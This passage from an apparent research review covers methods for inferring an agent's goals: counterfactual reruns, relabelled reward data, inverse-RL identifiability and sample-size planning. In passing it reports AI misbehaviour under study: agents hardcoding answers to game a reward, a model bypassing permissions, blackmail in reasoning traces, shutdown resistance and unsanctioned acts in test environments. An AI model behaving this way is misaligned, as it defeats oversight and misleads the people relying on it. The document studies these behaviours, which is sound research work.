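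Tools of this kind had helped in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to hide a quirk. Such a quirk tends to show up in the activations as content absent from the prompt, whereas the causes in the CHIVE cases were ordinary parts of the prompt. Most of those cases were also simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools may be more useful for sophisticated behaviour such as deceiving a grader. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. For example, a report that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the permissions alone, which is a counterfactual claim.

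### Asking the model about itself

An investigator who can't rerun a model in its original setting but can still question it might ask it what it would have done. Karvonen and colleagues trained two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes-or-no questions about how edits affect their own behaviour. On cases held back from training, both improved substantially and came within 0.03 of the score Opus achieved by reading the same transcripts.

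The improvement extended to a type of test not used in training, in which a user hints at an answer and the model must judge whether it would have answered differently without the hint. When the hint was the user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a story, Qwen3-8B always said before training that the hint had changed its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model never said so before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

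To test whether the models were drawing on private knowledge of their own workings, Karvonen and colleagues trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a test with hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

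### Changing the request to an agent

In some systems, the agent is available but the world it acted on can't be reset. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) considers a language model that configures a mobile phone network at an operator's request and then reports how the network performed. Afterwards, the operator wants to know what the model would have reported if the request had been different.

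Running the agent again with the new request would mix the effect of the request with the effect of new chance events, so the method reuses the original ones. When a language model chooses its next word, a program can add a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and take the word with the highest total. If the program stores those random numbers, it can use them again when it replays the agent with the new request. The phone network's chance events, such as bursts of traffic, were never recorded, so a neural network estimates them from the log. A simulator then combines this estimate with the agent's new configuration to predict how the phone network would have performed, and the agent writes its report from that prediction.

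The researchers compared the results of 100 such changes with true counterfactuals, obtained by rerunning the network under the same random seed. GPT-4 judged which of three candidate reports was closest to the true one. It chose the method's report in 92% of cases, a report from a fresh run of the actual network in 8%, and never a report from a fresh run of the simulator. A prediction that uses the log can thus be closer to the counterfactual for one episode than a fresh run of the actual network with different random events. However, the "actual" network was itself a detailed simulation, and the simulator used for prediction was a simplified version of it, so a real network might be harder to predict.

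The method can also produce a set of reports that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Farzaneh and colleagues needed 150 cases with known true counterfactuals to set the thresholds for this. The guarantee covers new cases only if they resemble those 150, and collecting the original cases requires rerunning the system.

### When a prediction can stand in for a run

A predicted counterfactual can replace a run if the predictor's error rate on similar agents and similar changes is known and is low enough for the decision being made. Suppose an edit is equally likely to matter or not, and Opus, reading only the transcript, predicts that it matters. If Opus is as accurate as it was on Gemma, the probability that the edit matters rises from 0.50 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.26) = 0.74. That is enough to decide which of a thousand logs to examine first, but it is weak evidence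 for a claim about one model's motive. A drop from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30 leaves far less doubt.

A prediction is not evidence about the agent's goal if the predictor derived it from an assumed goal. In the gated room, the 0.992 probability of the red pill was calculated from the 0.996 probability of a red-loving agent and the reference agents' habits. An analyst who counted the predicted red pill as a second observation would raise the probability of a red-loving agent from 0.996 to 0.99998 without any new observation. A predictor trained on actual reruns of similar agents is different, because its predictions carry information from those runs.

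The analyst can check the estimate by repeating the calculation with other plausible priors and with extra candidate goals. If the answer barely changes, it depends mostly on the log rather than on those assumptions. If adding one type of agent changes it from 0.99 to 0.50, as in the gated room, the analyst should report both figures and look for a log in which the other gate was open.

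## Using contrasting trajectories to score and train agents

The contrasts that help an investigator identify an agent's goal can also improve the scores that developers use to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and a training program makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, which is trained to score trajectories. If its training examples are all successes, many scoring rules fit them equally well, just as many goals fit a single trajectory. Developers can add contrast by pairing one trajectory with several instructions, comparing several trajectories for one instruction, or repeating the same behaviour in altered environments.

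### One video, several instructions

Large collections of robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A reward model that gave every video the top score would be right about nearly all of them but useless for training a robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failure examples from these demonstrations without recording new video. Its reward model takes a video and an instruction and scores the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

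Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove.

| Video | Instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Put the pepper in the pot | 5 |
| Whole run | Put the pepper on the shelf | 2 to 4, because the robot did move the pepper |
| Whole run | Clean the pot | 1 |
| Run cut off partway | Put the pepper in the pot | 1 to 4, depending on the cut |

The whole run has three different scores, so the reward model can't learn them from the video alone. It can't learn them from the instruction alone either, because the original instruction has a lower score when the video stops early.

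The relabelling takes four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes the video.
2. It plans several ways for the run to fall short of an instruction, from no success to near success.
3. A second model, Qwen3, writes one instruction for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set against the scoring rules. If it finds an inconsistency, the program generates a new set.

The clipped videos go through a similar check. People checked only the 2,831 test examples, so some of the 45,072 training examples may have wrong scores. Both sets also include runs from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials with natural failures and human scores.

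The table shows how the choice of training data affected the smaller of two reward models. The error is the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one.

| Training data | Error, all test examples | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
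| The same, with relabelled instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the manufactured failures made the model worse overall than its untrained version, probably because it learned to score most demonstrations highly. Relabelling reversed most of that decline, but the model beat its untrained version only when training also included the clipped videos. Neither addition made much difference on RoboArena's natural failures. Many of the other test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so part of the overall gain may reflect familiarity with the kind of failures that process produces.

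Lee and colleagues also used the larger reward model to train a real robot arm. The arm's success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 10% when Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the rewards and 75% when a person did. For opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 45% with Gemini's rewards and 90% with a person's. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because the two reward models differ in many other ways.

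A robot that puts the pepper in the pot out of habit still scores a 5 when that is the instruction, so developers also need to give it other instructions in the same scene.

### New instructions with new endings

A policy that learns by imitation needs examples of instructions being followed, whereas a relabelled failure shows one not being followed. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) creates the needed examples by giving recorded runs new endings. In one example, a robot drove straight down a walkway. A vision-language model is given an image from the run and proposes an instruction the robot could have followed, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the simple command "turn right". A separate policy that takes only simple commands then generates the movements, which replace the rest of the recorded run.

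Glossop and colleagues explain why this should help with a lower bound:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Here a is the action, ℓ is the full instruction, o is what the robot observes and c is the simple command. The left side is the information about the action that the instruction adds to the observation, which is the quantity Lian and colleagues bound from above. If every run at that spot goes straight on, both terms on the right are 0, so the lower bound doesn't guarantee that the instruction adds any information. If the data contain equally many runs that go left, right and straight on, and each instruction implies exactly one of these, the lower bound is log₂ 3 − 0 ≈ 1.58 bits. A policy can then reproduce the data only by using the instruction.

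In tests with 27 instructions in three real environments, the new labels doubled the success rate of a navigation policy. Glossop and colleagues found a similar gain for a robot arm that had to pick up one of several objects. However, no robot carried out the invented endings, so there are no camera images from after the turn. The policy therefore learns how to begin the new behaviour but gets no direct training in how to continue it.

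### When two instructions share a movement

Pairing a movement with a different instruction doesn't always produce an example of failure. "Put the bottle on the rack" and "put the bottle in the cabinet" both begin with reaching for the bottle. If a program took the reach from a run that followed the rack instruction and labelled it a failure for the cabinet instruction, it would penalise a correct movement. The problem is most serious for methods that score short stretches of movement, as *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) does.

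One method starts with successful demonstrations and replaces the instruction, the movement or both. If it replaces only one, it treats the result as a mismatch. It avoids replacements very similar to the original, which might still be correct, and very different ones, which would be too easy to reject. If it replaces both, the new movement comes from a run that followed the new instruction and may well be correct in the old scene too, so the method treats these pairs as unlabelled.

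A standard technique called positive-unlabelled learning can use such pairs without deciding which are correct. It estimates the loss from the true mismatches as

loss from mismatches = max(0, U − p × C)

U is the average loss when the program treats every unlabelled pair as a mismatch, C is the average loss when it treats known correct pairs as mismatches, and p is the assumed share of correct pairs among the unlabelled ones. Suppose 30 of 100 unlabelled pairs are correct, and the loss from treating a pair as a mismatch is 2.0 if the pair is correct and 0.2 if it isn't. Then U is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74. Subtracting pC = 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60 leaves 0.14, the contribution of the 70 mismatches, though this estimate is accurate only if p is close to the true share.

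The reward combines two learned scores:

r = (1 − w) log D_expert + w log D_match

D_expert is the estimated probability that a movement came from a demonstration rather than from the policy, D_match is the estimated probability that it fits the instruction, and w sets their relative weight. With w = 0.5, a skilful movement towards the wrong object might have a D_expert of 0.9 and a D_match of 0.1, giving a reward of −1.20. With the right object and both scores at 0.9, the reward would be −0.11.

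Kondoh and colleagues used this reward to train π0.5 on recorded data alone, then tested it on LIBERO-PRO. The figures are average success rates over four groups of tasks.

| What changed in the test | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning without relabelling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 24.8% | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Object positions | 26.8% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| Object appearance | 86.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
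| Wording of the instruction | 94.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Relabelling accounts for about 10 points of the 16-point gain on changed tasks, but only about 3 points of the 14-point gain on moved objects. This makes sense because training on mismatched instructions teaches the policy which movement belongs to which request, but little about where an object has gone. The benefit of the unlabelled pairs is less clear. Adding them to a simpler version of the method raised success on changed tasks by 4.8 points and lowered it on moved objects by 3.5. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so both differences could be due to chance.

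The method also estimates how good each movement is during a run. In one run, this estimate dipped slightly just after the robot grasped a bottle. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that the robot's target was ambiguous at that moment, because the bottle went on the rack in some demonstrations and in the cabinet in others.

### Telling a good run from a near miss

Developers also train agents by comparing two trajectories for the same instruction. The comparison is most useful when the worse trajectory is nearly right, because a judge can reject an obvious failure without understanding the task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test of whether judges can recognise such near misses. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories by tool-using agents, and both trajectories in a pair start from the same user request and available tools.

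About 70% of the runs came from ordinary attempts by several language models, including their natural mistakes. The researchers made others by applying fixed rules, such as dropping one of the user's constraints, changing a budget figure or repeating a failed tool call unchanged. They made the closest near misses by having a language model spoil one aspect of what the agent wrote in a high-scoring run, leaving the tool calls and their results untouched. For example, a user might lower the limit for a hotel from £150 to £100 halfway through a conversation. The good run then recommends a room for £90, while the near miss recommends one for £140 from the same search results.

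Three language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. They sent conflicting scores for further review and discarded runs that remained ambiguous. A separate judge then had to agree on which run in each pair was better. Two people also compared 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86).

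The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy across seven categories, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5 was correct in 84.8% of pairs about refusing unsafe requests but in only 45.8% of hard planning tasks with several turns. Several judges did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. If a developer used Qwen-Plus to train an agent on pairs like these, it would reward the worse run in about three in ten comparisons.

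Some of these errors would teach an agent the wrong goal. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred a run that completed the original plan over one that followed the new request. An agent trained on those judgements would learn to finish the old task, as many robot policies already do when the instruction changes.

### Whether a second run helps a judge infer the goal

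Plan-RewardBench has judges pick the better of two runs, rather than infer what the agent was trying to achieve. Both runs take place under the same conditions, so a pair may not help distinguish between candidate goals.

The results suggest that showing a judge a second run has a drawback. As runs got longer, accuracy fell more steeply for judges that read both runs together than for models that scored each run separately, probably because reading both doubled the amount of text. The best model that scored runs separately was correct in 69.2% of pairs, almost as many as Qwen-Plus, which read them together. Because these were different models, the figures don't show how the same judge would do with one run and with two.

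A direct test would use agents whose goals the researchers had already confirmed, such as one that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level. A judge would receive one ordinary run, two ordinary runs, or one ordinary run and one with the coin moved. The two ordinary runs would control for the extra text. By Bayes' rule, only the run with the moved coin should help an ideal observer tell the goals apart. If a language model improved as much with a second ordinary run, it would be gaining confidence from repetition.

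### Agreement in every altered copy

A reward can also test whether the same behaviour still works after the environment changes. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to prepare language models for data analysis. A program runs a random query on a database, hides the query and shows the agent the result. The agent can explore the database and must then write a query that produces the same result. The easiest way to cheat is to write a query that prints the result without reading the database.

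To prevent this, the program runs both queries on K altered copies of the database, which the agent never sees. Each copy lacks 30% of the rows from every table with at least 20 rows. There are two copies for tasks in SQL, the standard database language, and three for tasks in the Python library pandas, where the program also rescales columns of measurements. The reward is

R = (1 + w(1 − t/t_max)) × min(m₁, …, m_K)

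Each m is the agreement between the two results in one copy, from 0 to 1. The first factor is a bonus for speed, where t is the number of turns the agent took, t_max is the maximum allowed, and w is 0.5.

For a small example, suppose a shop's database lists 40 orders and the hidden query counts those sent to Leeds.

| Agent's query | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
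| Count orders sent to Leeds | 12 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Print the number 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Count orders paid for by card | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

All three queries give the right answer on the original database. On copy 1, the printed number is wrong, but the count of card payments still happens to be right. On copy 2, the card query is wrong too. If the reward used the average agreement instead of the minimum, the card query would still get half the full reward.

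Extra copies help only if the alterations can separate the shortcut from the intended query. If every order to Leeds was paid for by card and no other order was, the number of card orders would match the number of Leeds orders however many rows the program deleted. Someone would have to add a Leeds order paid for in cash, just as someone had to move the coin in the video game.

When trained without the copies, the agent stopped consulting the database and wrote the answers directly into its queries. Its accuracy on 208 new tasks fell from 28.1% before training to 16.8%, while training with the copies raised it to 46.1%. The benefit carried over to ordinary data analysis. After further training on annotated tasks, models that had gone through this preparation scored over 9 points higher on average than models that hadn't.

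In another test, an agent had to work out which of 64 possible versions of a sales table it was querying, so it started with 6 bits of uncertainty. The prepared agents also did better here, reducing this uncertainty more effectively than the unprepared ones. But neither test's reward or score depends on what the agent was trying to achieve.

### Labelling a run by its outcome

A developer can also make training data from a single run by working out afterwards which instruction it would have satisfied. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that use applications such as GitHub and Notion. Most of the agents' runs fail, and pairing failed runs with their original instructions would teach a model to associate mistakes with those requests. A language model therefore reads each run and writes a new instruction that describes what the agent achieved. For example, if an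 agent is told to move overdue tasks to an archive but only creates the archive page, the new instruction might be "create an archive page".

This describes the outcome correctly but not the agent's intention. The method removes the agent's written reasoning before the language model reads the run, because that reasoning reflects the original request and may include successes that never happened. For a run by the coin-collecting agent, the method could produce "touch the coin at the end of the level", which doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

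AgentBrew then gives each step a credit:

credit = log P(new instruction | steps so far) − log P(new instruction | earlier steps)

Suppose the probability of the instruction "create an archive page" stays at 0.02 after a failed tool call, then rises to 0.16 when the agent creates the page. The failed call gets a credit of 0, and the successful one gets log(0.16/0.02) ≈ 2.08. Training gives more weight to steps with higher credits. This resembles updating a belief about the agent's goal, but the instruction came from the same run, so a high credit means only that the step helps identify the outcome.

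For training, the outcome may be all that matters. A model trained with the new instructions completed 14.2% of the Notion test tasks, compared with 7.1% for one trained with the originals. These percentages fit a test of 28 tasks, which would mean four completed tasks against two. A score that gives partial credit rose from 65.6 to 70.1. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the method could also recover what people intended from logs of their use of an application. That is harder, because someone who gave up halfway or clicked the wrong button did not intend the recorded outcome.

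### Checking what a reward function favours

A learned reward function may favour something its designers didn't intend. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes checking such a function with pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge. The user sees both trajectories and the average reward the function gives to each.

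In their example, a car that drives straight receives a reward of 4, while one that swerves towards the other lane receives 2. The reward function may be penalising the swerve or the closeness to the other lane, and this pair alone doesn't show which. A third trajectory in which the car swerves away from the other lane would help to distinguish the two.

A search program chooses the pairs by six criteria: a large difference in reward, similar trajectories, variety among the pairs, a starting point where the choice of action matters, a realistic alternative, and short trajectories. In the experiments, giving more weight to the difference in reward did the most to make the pairs informative. But a pair with equal rewards can also be useful, because it may show which differences between trajectories don't affect the reward.

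Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from demonstrations in a small simulated world, where the player rescues people from a burning building. A neural network, standing in for the human user, was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards for new trajectories. It predicted much better after training on pairs chosen by the search than on random pairs, but even then its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards. The study covered one reward function in one environment and included no human users, who would probably need far fewer and simpler examples.

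An investigator can test a reward function on any trajectory, including one that no agent would produce. For the pepper task, the investigator could compare the scores for a video of the pepper in the pot and a video of the gripper holding it just above the pot. If both scored 5, the maximum, a robot could get the highest reward without letting go of the pepper.

Even if a reward function passes such tests, an agent trained on it may not adopt the intended goal. The coin-collecting agent learned a proxy goal from a reward function that would have passed.

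## How many environments and runs are needed, and what they cost

After choosing what to change, an investigator should set the number of environments before the number of runs in each, because more runs in an environment can't distinguish two goals that call for the same behaviour there.

### What one environment can never show

Doubling every reward leaves an agent's best policy unchanged, and so does a less obvious operation, potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999):

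r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the reward for a step from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less the agent values a reward for each step of delay. The potential Φ can be any function that gives a number to each state.

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to its total reward. The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the agent discounts to γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as does every later pair, leaving only −Φ(s₀). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that every policy starting in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that the values of all the actions in a state also shift equally for an agent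 that sometimes makes mistakes, so its mistakes don't change either.

For example, a corridor has three squares: the start, the middle and the coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Φ is 0.5 for the middle square and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward function gives 0.45 for entering the middle and 0.5 for touching the coin, as if the agent liked the middle for its own sake. But stepping back to the start gives −0.5, which after discounting exactly cancels the 0.45. Walking from the start to the coin has a discounted return of 0.9 under both functions. So no run in this corridor can show whether the agent values the middle for its own sake or only as a way to reach the coin.

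Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much the reward can still vary when an investigator knows the policy perfectly. They assume a nearly optimal agent, like Baker and colleagues' planner. In a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, there are 400 unknown rewards, one for each move from each square. The four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 numbers, one per square, that the investigator can choose freely and still explain the behaviour.

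### Two environments and the rank condition

Cao and colleagues also proved that a second environment can remove this freedom. If the agent has the same reward function in both environments, and the two differ enough in their discount factors or in what the actions do, the investigator can recover the reward function up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision.

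Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. The investigator can recover the reward function if and only if

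rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of rows left after removing every row that is a combination of the others.

Suppose an agent is always in one of two rooms, A or B, and can choose "stay" or "move". There are two states, so the rank must be 3. In the first environment, γ is 0.5 and both actions always work. The investigator could pair this environment with any of three others.

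| Second environment | γ | "Stay" works | "Move" works | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patient agent | 0.9 | Always | Always | 3 |
| Sticky door | 0.5 | Always | Half the time | 3 |
| Both changed | 0.8 | Three quarters of the time | Always | 2 |

The last environment changes more than the other two but adds nothing, and its matrix shows why. Each entry is 1 if the row and column refer to the same room and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability of ending up in the column's room.

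```
             First environment    Second environment
               A       B            A       B
Stay in A     0.5     0.0          0.4    −0.2
Stay in B     0.0     0.5         −0.2     0.4
Move from A   1.0    −0.5          1.0    −0.8
Move from B  −0.5     1.0         −0.8     1.0
```

The third row is twice the first minus the second, and the fourth is twice the second minus the first, so only two rows are independent. The following reward functions therefore produce identical behaviour in both environments.

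| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes staying in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped version | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in terms of shaping. A second environment doesn't help if one potential changes the rewards in the first environment in the same way that another potential changes them in the second. Here the potentials are −1 for A and 1 for B in the first environment, and −5/6 for A and 5/6 for B in the second.

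Such coincidences seem to be rare when the environments differ at random. Rolland and colleagues generated random transitions for 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 attempts. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped was enough. But an environment can satisfy the condition and still be nearly useless. Changing γ from 0.5 to 0.51 in the two rooms gives a rank of 3, yet small errors in the measured behaviour would become large errors in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity often decides whether the method works in practice.

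Adding environments can't reveal some of an agent's preferences. For example, if the weather changes by itself, the agent's behaviour can't show whether it prefers sunny days. Rolland and colleagues tested a version of this problem in a windy grid, where behaviour under four wind distributions revealed as much as adding more would have. The reward function remained ambiguous, but agents trained on the recovered reward function still behaved optimally under new winds. An investigator who only wants to predict behaviour can therefore stop adding environments before the goal is certain.

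The theorems also require the reward to depend only on the state and the action. If it could also depend on the next state, potential shaping would preserve the optimal policy in every layout with the same γ, so changing the layout would never help distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

### Choosing every environment freely

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many environments an investigator would need with complete control over what the actions do. They assume that each state has its own reward and that the agent always acts optimally. Their method has two stages:

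1. Pair the states, let the agent choose between the two in each pair, and keep the winners. Repeating this finds the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

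Each environment can test many states at once. With 100 states, finding the best state takes seven environments, finding the worst takes seven more, and another seven narrow every state's value to within 0.01, so 21 are enough. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

Real investigators have less control, since they can build walls in a maze but can't make one step carry a mouse across it. Amin and Singh simulated this with a ten-by-ten maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method got at least one square's value wrong by more than 5 on average. An agent that walked to the most valuable square through a less valuable one looked just like one taking the shortest path. Moving the walls so that the most valuable square was far away and the less valuable one was close showed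 whether the agent valued the closer square at all, and roughly how much.

### When the assumptions fail

An investigator whose method assumes near-optimal behaviour will mistake clumsiness or a false belief for a preference. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the agent doesn't match how people behave. Their results hold for other patterns of random choice, but the investigator still has to know which pattern applies.

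The recovery can also depend on rare actions. In the two rooms with γ = 0.9, an agent that always took the best action would stay in A and leave B under both reward functions in the table. The two functions differ only in how often the agent chooses the worse action, and measuring a small frequency takes many runs.

It is reasonable to assume that the coin-collecting agent has the same goal in every environment, because nobody retrains it between levels. The assumption is doubtful for a language model that takes its goal partly from the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues found that stating a goal in the prompt, or describing a conflict between the model's goal and people's, made unsanctioned acts more common in 92% of the cases where these changes had a clear effect. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that each effect is typically a factor of about 1.5. An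 investigator who rewrites a prompt to create a second environment may therefore be comparing behaviour under two different goals.

If the two policies pursue different goals, you can sometimes tell from the data, because no single reward function fits both. But a function may also fit both by accident and describe neither goal. It is safer to leave the wording that sets the goal unchanged and vary only the files, tools or obstacles that the model encounters.

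### How many runs

Most investigators don't need a complete reward function. They want to know whether a change made some behaviour more or less common. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning chance alone would produce a false alarm in 1 of 20 comparisons. The number 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, the probability of detecting a real difference.

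| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 65% and 35% | 43 |
| 65% and 54% | 312 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,319 |

The first two rows match two edits to the funding email. Detecting the effect of removing the risk to investors takes about seven times as many runs as detecting the effect of removing the ethical content. When the difference is very large, such as 95% versus 5% in a level where the coin isn't at the end, five runs per condition are enough with an exact test.

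These figures are for a single planned comparison. An investigator who tries seven edits has seven chances of a false alarm, and correcting for this by dividing the significance level by seven raises the first figure from 43 to 68. Testing whether two motives overlap takes about four times as many runs in total as a single comparison, because it needs four conditions instead of two, and about twice as many runs in each to detect an interaction of the same size.

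If a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the true rate and (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of seeing no cases. Google DeepMind saw no resistance to shutdown in 1,000 runs, which puts the limit at about 0.3%, so a million uses could still include about 3,000 cases. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs with no cases.

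Zeros are common in practice. GPT-5 committed no unsanctioned acts in ten of the eleven environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built, with 317 to 793 runs in each. The upper limits on its rate of such acts are therefore between about 0.4% and 0.9%, averaged over the versions of each environment. Zeros also don't show which factors matter, since removing a threat can't lower a rate that is already zero.

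### More runs or more environments

All these formulas treat the runs as independent, but 100 runs of one scenario share its wording and its flaws. If an investigator makes m runs in each environment, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs in the same environment are no more alike than runs in different ones, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose ρ is 0.1. A thousand runs spread over ten environments are then worth about 92 independent runs, while the same thousand spread over 100 environments are worth about 526. This matters when the claim is about the agent's behaviour in general. For a claim about one scenario, repeating that scenario is the right approach.

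Twelve two-valued factors have 4,096 combinations, so running each combination 43 times would take 176,128 runs. If each run instead uses a random combination, about half of the runs will have each value of any one factor. Then 86 runs are enough to compare a factor's two values if the difference, averaged over the other factors, is as large as 65% against 35%.

The UK study needed random sampling. Its factors had two to eight values each, which gives 7,372,800 combinations in an environment that includes every factor. It averaged about 2,500 samples for each model in each environment, so the researchers never observed most combinations. They can estimate average effects well, but they could easily miss a behaviour that occurs only with one particular combination of five factors.

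### What each kind of test costs

| Test | Main cost | Scale of a published example |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling old trajectories | Checking the new labels | RoboReward: people checked 2,831 test examples |
| Rerunning in simulation | Building a simulator that can reset | LIBERO-CF: 2,500 attempts per model |
| Editing prompts | Designing edits that change one thing | UK study: 11 environments |
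| Resampling reasoning | Computation | *Thought Branches*: 100 continuations for every sentence |
| Running a physical robot | Time and supervision | Fang and colleagues: ten attempts per instruction |

Relabelling needs no new runs, but it also adds no evidence about the goal behind the original run.

The cost of the other tests depends on both the number of runs and their length. Suppose a language model reads and writes 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run at $10 per million tokens, and a robot needs five minutes per attempt, including putting the objects back.

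| Aim | Total runs | Language model | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 65% from 35% | 86 | $17 | 7 hours |
| Tell 10% from 5% | 870 | $174 | 73 hours |
| Limit an unseen behaviour to 0.01% | 30,000 | $6,000 | 2,500 hours |

This explains why robot experiments are small, and small experiments can detect only large effects. Lee and colleagues' towel task had 20 trials for each source of rewards. Their model's rewards did better than Gemini's, and that difference is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014 on an exact test). They did worse than a person's rewards, but that difference could well be chance (p ≈ 0.19).

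With prompt edits, people's time can be a bigger constraint than computing time. Järviniemi and colleagues say their biggest obstacle to adding environments was designing ones where all twelve factors made sense. They also had to check the environments for errors and refine the instructions for the language models that judged the runs. They dropped three models they had planned to study, including GPT-5 Pro, because their tokens cost far more than the other models'. They suggest having language models simulate environments. This would be much cheaper, but the environments would be less structured and perhaps worse.

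Resampling takes a lot of computation because each sentence needs its own set of runs. Macar and colleagues call this the method's main limitation and think the method is better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. With 100 continuations per sentence, 20 pieces of reasoning of 50 sentences each require 100,000 continuations for one model. To study how a model judged job applications, they used fewer continuations per sentence. They collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of an application, resampled once from each sentence and then grouped similar sentences. If each piece has 50 sentences, this design requires 25,000 continuations per version and covers 25 times as many pieces of reasoning.

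Writing a sentence by hand and inserting it into the reasoning costs even less, but the result can be misleading. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that was heading for blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text around them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself at that point. They also changed the final rate of blackmail much less. An investigator who relied on handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the ideas they expressed didn't matter.

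### An order of work

An investigator with a limited budget can start with the cheapest steps and stop once the remaining candidate goals no longer affect the decision at hand:

1. Compare the available changes on paper. If the environments are small enough to describe as matrices, check the rank condition as well.
2. Search existing logs for a distinguishing condition that occurred by chance.
3. Make five to ten runs with the most informative change. If the behaviour switches almost completely, a few more runs will confirm it.
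4. If the difference is smaller, use those runs to guess the two rates, calculate the sample size, and collect that many fresh runs in a simulator or with edited prompts.
5. Repeat the test in several different environments before adding more runs to the first.
6. If more than one motive remains, test them together.
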